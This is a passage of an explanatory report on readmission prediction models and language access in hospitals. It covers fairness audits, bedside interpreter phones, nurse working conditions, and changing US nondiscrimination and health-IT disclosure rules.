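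The policy also produces more varied data, because some patients leave early when many arrive, while similar patients stay longer when few do. Liu and colleagues prove that, under the policy's assumptions, random arrivals give every type of patient some chance of leaving after each possible length of stay. If the model has the right mathematical form, enough data can then correct an initial error. If the same numbers of patients arrived every day, one group could still always leave early, and the error could persist.

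The team tested the policy in simulations based on an Indiana hospital's records from 2010 to 2017. They started with a model that underestimated Black patients' risk and retrained it 50 times. The table compares the policy with the best version of each alternative.

| | Discharge-up-to policy | Fixed threshold | Threshold that changes with the number of patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical prediction error (root mean squared error) | 0.095 | 0.121 | 0.123 |
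| Difference in error between Black and White patients | 0.0113 | 0.0110 | 0.0114 |
| Difference in adjusted readmission cost | 0.054 | 0.086 | 0.144 |

Prediction error fell by about a quarter, but the gap in error between Black and White patients did not shrink. The last row subtracts the readmission risk that would remain even after the longest possible stay, eight days. This adjusted gap fell by 40% to 63%, but White patients had started with the higher adjusted cost, so the reduction was less of a gain for Black patients than it sounds. Black patients' unadjusted readmission costs were about the same under every policy. Liu and colleagues suggest that Black patients may gain less from a longer stay if they have poor access to care afterwards, and recommend improving that access as well.

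The paper has some inconsistent figures. Its main text reports a 32% fall in prediction error, not a quarter, and a sample of 17,947 patients, while the appendix reports 26,121. The simulation can show that the policy caused the differences between simulated outcomes, but not that it would reduce readmissions in a real hospital. The assumed effect of a longer stay comes from past records, in which doctors chose which patients to keep longer. The team compared groups only by race, so the results don't cover differences by language.

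### What happened when a hospital used CHARTwatch?

CHARTwatch is one of the few models in clinical use for which researchers have compared predictions, care and outcomes across social groups. St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto began using it on its general medicine wards in 2020. It predicts death or transfer to intensive care during a hospital stay, not a return after discharge, so its accuracy can't be used to judge a readmission model. But it shows how a hospital can trace a score's effects on care and outcomes.

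CHARTWatch uses more than 100 items from each patient's record and alerts staff when the risk is high. After an alert, senior staff assess the patient right away and nurses check on the patient every one to two hours, according to Unity Health Toronto's *CHARTWatch AI tool reduces risk of unanticipated death in hospitalized patients* (2024).

In *Evaluating sociodemographic bias in a deployed machine-learned patient deterioration model*, Colacci, Pou-Prom and colleagues (2025) compared the model's performance across patients grouped by age, sex, homelessness, and the wealth and racial or newcomer make-up of their neighbourhoods. In each group, the model identified a similar share of the patients who deteriorated. Its false positive rate was higher among the oldest patients but did not differ meaningfully by sex, homelessness or neighbourhood.

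After the hospital introduced the alerts, staff recorded vital signs more often in every group and prescribed more antibiotics. Steroid prescriptions rose in some groups, including patients from better-off neighbourhoods and patients from neighbourhoods with fewer racialised or newcomer residents. The largest difference was in code status orders, which record whether a patient wants resuscitation and similar treatment. Among homeless patients, the share with a new order rose from 2.7% to 27.5%, while other patients showed no significant change. The alerts may have prompted conversations that staff had neglected to have with homeless patients. Whether this made care fairer depends on how well the orders reflected what patients wanted, which these figures don't measure.

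Deaths among patients not receiving palliative care fell from 2.1% to 1.6% overall. No single group had a statistically significant change after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons, but most groups were probably too small to show one. In a group with 1,000 admissions in each period, the same fall would mean 16 deaths instead of 21, a difference that chance could easily produce.

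This study compared patients before and after the hospital introduced the alerts. It adjusted for differences between the two groups, but it cannot show that the alerts caused the changes, particularly since the later period fell during the COVID-19 pandemic. The main evaluation of CHARTwatch had a stronger design. It compared 13,649 general medicine admissions with 8,470 admissions to other wards that had no alerts, as *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions* describes. This comparison helps rule out hospital-wide changes as the cause, but not other changes on the general medicine wards.

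Colacci and colleagues could not compare patients by language, because the hospital's language data were missing or unreliable. They also had no data on how staff responded to individual alerts, so if treatment changed more in one group than another, they could not tell whether staff had taken that group's alerts more seriously.

### Do bedside interpreter telephones reduce readmissions?

The best evidence that changing care can reduce returns among patients with LEP comes from a San Francisco hospital. *Convenient Access to Professional Interpreters in the Hospital Decreases Readmission Rates* (Karliner, Pérez-Stable and Gregorich, 2017) studied patients aged 50 and over on one medical floor. In July 2008, the hospital put a telephone with two handsets at the bedside of every patient with LEP. Staff could press a button at any hour to reach a professional interpreter for any of more than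 100 languages. Before then, they had to find one of at most five such phones kept on carts on the floor. Eight months later, the hospital had to remove the phones from the bedsides because of building work, although 32 to 44 stayed on the floor.

| | 18 months before | 8 months with bedside phones | 10 months after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpreter calls per discharged patient with LEP | 1.7 | 7.9 | 5.9 |
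| 30-day readmissions, patients with LEP | 17.8% | 13.4% | 20.3% |
| 30-day readmissions, English speakers | 16.7% | 19.7% | 17.6% |
| Adjusted odds ratio, LEP against English (95% interval) | 1.07 (0.85–1.35) | 0.64 (0.43–0.95) | 1.09 (0.80–1.48) |

The design is stronger than a simple before-and-after comparison because English speakers on the same floor provide a check for other changes. The readmission rate also rose again once the bedside phones were gone, which supports the idea that they helped. But the study can only suggest that the phones caused the improvement, since the hospital did not assign them at random and the result comes from one floor over eight months.

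Readmissions fell by 4.4 percentage points among patients with LEP but rose by 3.0 among English speakers. Karliner and colleagues cannot explain the rise, which accounts for about two-fifths of the change between the groups and makes the effect less certain. If something made all patients on the floor more likely to return, the phones may have prevented more readmissions than the fall of 4.4 points suggests. If the rise was chance, the true effect is probably smaller.

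The other difficulty is that interpreter use remained high after the benefit disappeared. Chinese speakers, who made up half of the patients with LEP, still had 7.4 calls per discharge, down from 8.7. The fall was much larger for Spanish speakers, from 8.5 to 4.3, perhaps because staff went back to using their own partial Spanish. Readmission rates for each language would have helped test whether the phones were responsible, but the study gives only the combined rate.

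The claimed savings are too high. Karliner and colleagues estimate that the phones prevented 119 readmissions and saved $161,404 a month. But the readmission analysis included only 365 discharges of patients with limited English proficiency during those eight months, so a 4.4-point fall in their readmission rate means about 16 fewer readmissions. Using the study's cost figures, that would save about $19,000 a month after paying for the calls. The phones would still have saved more than they cost, although the vendor had supplied the equipment free.

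An earlier Massachusetts study had a similar result. Patients who had an interpreter at both admission and discharge were less likely to be readmitted for the same diagnosis within 30 days (UMass Medical School, 2012). All the patients had an interpreter at some point, so the study compared when they had one. Its design is weaker than Karliner's because patients who had an interpreter at both times may have differed in other ways, such as arriving and leaving when more staff were on duty.

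Interpreter phones may not suit every conversation. In *Nurses' Experiences of Working With Healthcare Interpreters When Caring for Patients*, 14 American nurses who had used bedside interpreter phones said in focus groups that the phones were convenient for everyday conversation, but that they preferred an interpreter in the room for complicated discharges and for teaching patients about their medicines. The hypothetical patient with two kinds of water tablet would need such teaching.

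### Do nurses' working conditions matter?

Interpreters help little if nurses have no time to call them. The New Jersey study of 1.3 million emergency patients, by Muir, Sliwinski and Lasater, compared hospitals by how nurses described their working conditions. Good conditions included enough staff, supportive managers and a say in decisions such as when to start using an interpreter. Penn LDI reports that patients with LEP were 1.3 percentage points less likely to return within 72 hours at hospitals with good conditions than at those with poor ones. If 5% would otherwise have returned, as in the New York study, that difference is about a quarter of their revisits.

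The difference between patients with limited English proficiency and English speakers was also smaller at hospitals with good working conditions for nurses. But the study was observational, so it cannot show that better conditions caused the smaller difference. Hospitals that treat nurses well may also have more money, more interpreters or healthier patients.

The same limitation applies to the companion study by Sliwinski and colleagues, which linked readmissions to a hospital's share of patients with LEP only where nurses had poor working conditions. For every 10-point rise in that share, the odds of readmission among patients with LEP were 1.06 times as high where conditions were poor (1.04 to 1.08) and 1.02 times as high where they were good (0.99 to 1.06). The intervals overlap, so the evidence that good conditions remove the problem is weaker than the study's conclusion suggests. A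 hospital that improved staffing on some wards before others could learn more by comparing how returns changed on each.

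## What do current rules require of hospitals and software makers?

American hospitals must provide interpreters free of charge, and they must not discriminate through the prediction models they use. But federal rules do not specify how to check a model for unfairness. From 28 December 2026, federal rules will no longer require makers of certified health record software to disclose how their predictive tools work, so hospitals will have to get that information themselves.

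### Section 1557 and decision tools

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health insurance law, prohibits discrimination by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) issued the current regulations in 2024, and eCFR's *Nondiscrimination in Health Programs or Activities* (2024) contains them as they stood in mid-July 2026. They apply to HHS itself, the Act's insurance marketplaces and every organisation that receives HHS funds, which includes nearly all hospitals. They do not apply to a software company that receives no such funds, even if it built the model, and the hospital that uses the model is responsible.

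The regulation on "patient care decision support tools", 45 CFR 92.210, has three parts:

- A hospital must not discriminate through its use of these tools.
- It must make "reasonable efforts" to identify tools with inputs that measure race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability.
- For each tool it identifies, it must make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of discrimination.

Hospitals had until 1 May 2025 to comply with the last two. The definition of a tool includes non-automated tools, so a LACE score calculated on paper counts if staff use it to support clinical decisions. Choosing which patients a nurse should call about their medicines is probably a clinical decision, but forecasting a hospital's Medicare readmission penalty probably isn't.

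The regulation does not define "reasonable efforts". It sets no maximum gap between groups and doesn't specify which of the conflicting measures of fairness to use. For language services, the regulations do list factors for judging compliance, such as the importance of the communication to the patient. A hospital that keeps a list of its models and their inputs, compares error rates between groups and acts on large gaps would have a good case that its efforts were reasonable, while one that couldn't name the inputs would have a weak case.

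The duty to identify tools depends on a model's inputs, not on how well the model works for each group. The table shows how this duty would probably apply to inputs discussed earlier.

| Input | Does it trigger the duty to identify the tool? |
|---|---|
| Age, as in the Medicare and Penn models | Yes |
| Preferred language | Probably, as a measure of national origin |
| Chronic illnesses, as in LACE | Unclear, because some illnesses count as disabilities |
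| Insurance, income or neighbourhood | Probably not |
| Past emergency visits | Probably not |

This duty may therefore not apply to a model that disadvantages uninsured patients or people who avoid the hospital. The general ban on discrimination would still apply, but income and insurance are not protected characteristics.

The law covers language as part of national origin, which the regulations define to include the "linguistic characteristics of a national origin group". The regulations also require hospitals to have a written policy against national origin discrimination, "including limited English proficiency and primary language". According to a notice in the Federal Register (2026), a court has since struck down parts of the 2024 rule, including the paragraph on that policy, but only where they extended sex discrimination to gender identity. The notice does not list the regulation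 on decision tools among the affected provisions.

### Does an unintended gap break the law?

Suppose a model unintentionally misses 50% of returning patients with LEP but only 30% of returning English speakers. Lawyers call this *disparate impact*. Until July 2026, a hospital could violate HHS regulations by using criteria that had this effect. The regulations implemented Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which prohibits discrimination by race, colour or national origin in federally funded programmes.

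On 23 July 2026, HHS announced a rule ending disparate-impact liability under Title VI, effective immediately. Its Office for Civil Rights now looks for intentional discrimination, although it will still consider statistical gaps as evidence of intent. The Department of Justice (2025) had already rescinded parts of its own Title VI regulations. Patients already could not sue over disparate impact, because the Supreme Court ruled in 2001 that only the government could enforce those regulations, as the National Law Review explains. LeadingAge, an association of non-profit providers of care for older people, concludes that people with such complaints now have effectively no recourse under Title VI.

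The July rule also weakens Section 1557, because that law takes its specific prohibitions on national origin discrimination from the Title VI regulations. The rule's effect on the duty to reduce the risk of discrimination from decision tools is less clear. That duty makes most sense if it covers unintended disparities, since a hospital has little need to examine its software to learn whether the hospital itself intended to discriminate. But HHS may now read the duty more narrowly.

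### Can a hospital use language in a score or threshold?

The regulations neither ban nor approve language as an input. The *ACA Section 1557 Fact Sheet* on the Connecticut General Assembly's website says that the provision on decision tools is not meant to hinder their use. A hospital could argue that a model that uses language gives equal scores to patients at equal risk, but an English speaker could reply that her score would have been higher if she had spoken Spanish.

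Separate thresholds are legally riskier. Suppose a hospital calls English speakers whose predicted risk is at least 20% and patients with LEP whose predicted risk is at least 15%. At 17%, a Spanish speaker with LEP would get a call but an English speaker would not. Before July 2026, the hospital could have cited a Title VI provision that allowed special consideration of national origin to reach groups it was not serving adequately. LeadingAge lists that provision among those HHS removed. Section 1557's regulations still allow "nondiscriminatory steps" to overcome conditions that limit a group's participation, but they do not specify whether a lower threshold would qualify.

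Using patients' language to audit a model carries less legal risk because the audit does not directly change anyone's care. Using it to book an interpreter carries even less risk because the regulations require hospitals to offer one.

### What changed when English became the official language?

In March 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14224, which made English the official language of the United States and revoked a 2000 order requiring federal agencies to give people with LEP meaningful access to their programmes. The Department of Justice then withdrew its 2002 guidance for organisations it funds. The Department of Homeland Security withdrew similar guidance in July 2026 (AILA, *DHS Notice of Rescission of 2011 Limited English Proficiency Guidance*, 2026).

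Section 1557 still requires hospitals to provide language services, according to KFF's *Designating English as the Official Language of the United States*. Confusion about this is understandable because the requirements for federal agencies and for the programmes they fund had been similar for decades despite their different legal basis, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of Language-Access Requirements for Federally Funded Programs and Federal Agencies*.

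| Measure | Status in late 2026 | Whom it concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Executive order of 2000 on language access | Revoked, March 2025 | Mainly federal agencies |
| Justice Department guidance of 2002 | Withdrawn, March 2025 | Organisations funded by that department |
| Disparate-impact provisions in HHS's Title VI regulations | Removed, July 2026 | Hospitals and others funded by HHS |
| Title VI's ban on intentional discrimination | In force | All federally funded programmes |
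| Section 1557 and its language-access regulation | In force | Hospitals and others funded by HHS |

The July 2026 rule may matter more to hospitals than the order on English. HHS's *Summary of Guidance to Federal Financial Assistance Recipients Regarding Title VI*, still on its website that month, bases hospitals' language duties partly on 45 CFR 80.3(b)(2), which banned practices with discriminatory effects until HHS removed the ban. Hospitals now depend more on the Section 1557 regulation for a clear statement of their duties to patients with LEP.

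That regulation requires a hospital to take reasonable steps to give each person with LEP meaningful access to its services. When the nurse calls the hypothetical patient with heart failure, the hospital must offer a qualified interpreter if she needs one to follow the conversation. It can't require her daughter to interpret. The daughter may interpret if the patient asks for this in private, with a qualified interpreter present, and the hospital documents it. If the hospital uses software to translate the patient's instructions about water tablets, a qualified human translator must check the translation because accuracy is essential.

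The legal definition of LEP is also broader than the one most hospital studies use. It includes people whose primary language is not English and who speak English well enough but have trouble reading it. A patient recorded as an English speaker may therefore still be entitled to translated discharge instructions. Hospitals must have written procedures for how staff identify patients with LEP, but the regulation sets no accuracy standard for the language field.

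These duties apply whether or not a model flags the patient. If a hospital calls her, it must make the call understandable, but it is not required to call.

### Why are software makers losing their duty to disclose?

Until now, hospitals could learn about many commercial models through the federal certification programme for health record software. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of HHS, runs the programme. It is voluntary, but the National Law Review reports that more than 96% of hospitals use certified products.

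A 2024 rule called HTI-1 added requirements for predictive tools. Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes these as tools that learn relationships from training data and use them to produce predictions or recommendations. A readmission model that a developer supplies with its software fits this description. From January 2025, developers had to provide 31 "source attributes" for each tool, including its intended use, training data and performance. According to HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024), developers also had to disclose whether the tool used particular demographic data or social information about patients. They also had to manage the tool's risks.

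In October 2026, ONC finalised a successor called HTI-5. The proposed version would have removed 34 of the programme's 60 certification criteria (Reed Smith), but the final rule removed only 14 and revised seven (Vaidya, 2026, *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*). *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (Nonalgorithmic, 2026) reports that the final rule still ended both the disclosures and the risk-management requirement. Both remain in force until 28 December.

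ONC argued that clinicians rarely read the disclosures while treating patients and that the cost of complying discouraged investment. It also considered algorithm safety a matter for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, and for the nondiscrimination rules. HHS expects HTI-5 as a whole to save $1.55 billion.

ONC is probably right about clinicians, since a nurse with a list of patients to call has little reason to look up how a model was validated. But most public comments opposed the change, and some commenters pointed out that the main readers of this information were the hospital staff who buy and oversee software. Nonalgorithmic adds that many of these tools fall outside FDA review. The change also makes it harder for hospitals to comply with Section 1557, because they must still try to identify models that use age or language, but certification will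 no longer require suppliers to list the inputs.

The loss is limited because disclosure did not by itself make a model fair, and a developer's results might not have held at another hospital. The requirement also did little for hospitals that built their own models, since they already had access to the inputs and training data.

### What can a hospital ask of a vendor?

Hospitals can still demand the same information by contract. Nonalgorithmic recommends making the 31 attributes a condition of purchase and requiring them again with each update. In *Four Imperatives*, published in November 2026, Runquist urges health systems to examine tools before deployment, demand transparency from vendors, build equity into clinical work and make disparities visible. The article provides a pre-purchase checklist, sample contract clauses and criteria for deciding whether a model should keep race or ancestry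 as a variable. It focuses on race, so a hospital worried about language would have to add its own questions.

For a readmission or revisit model, the evidence on language and access to care suggests asking for at least the following:

- every input, and whether the recorded outcome includes returns to other hospitals;
- false negative rates by language at the threshold the hospital plans to use, with the number of returning patients behind each figure;
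- access to individual scores, so that the hospital can run its own audit;
- new results by group whenever the vendor retrains the model.

By pooling data from its customers, a vendor may be able to provide results by language that no single hospital could. Ten hospitals that each discharge 130 patients with LEP a year could together supply in one year the roughly 1,270 discharges needed to detect the 10-point gap in the earlier audit example. Their language fields would need to be reasonably accurate, and pooled results could still hide a problem at one hospital.

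Contracts favour large buyers. A small hospital may have to accept a vendor's standard terms. Safety-net hospitals, whose patients may have the most to lose, often have little money for legal and technical staff. Runquist proposes a tiered approach for both kinds of hospital. Hospitals could also negotiate as a group.

After purchase, a hospital should record when staff override a score and what happens to the patient. Nonalgorithmic illustrates the value of such records with a Medicare pilot that uses AI to review requests for treatment. In Texas, the software approved 62% of requests, and clinicians then approved more than half of the rest, raising the total to 84%. For readmission scores, similar records could show whether nurses skip flagged patients more often when a call needs an interpreter.

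Runquist also briefly maps the recommendations to the European Union's AI Act. The Act's main obligations for clinical software apply to "high-risk" systems, which include AI in medical devices that need outside assessment and systems for triaging emergency patients. A model that ranks discharged patients for follow-up calls does not triage emergency patients, so it would probably be high-risk only if it counts as a medical device that needs outside assessment.
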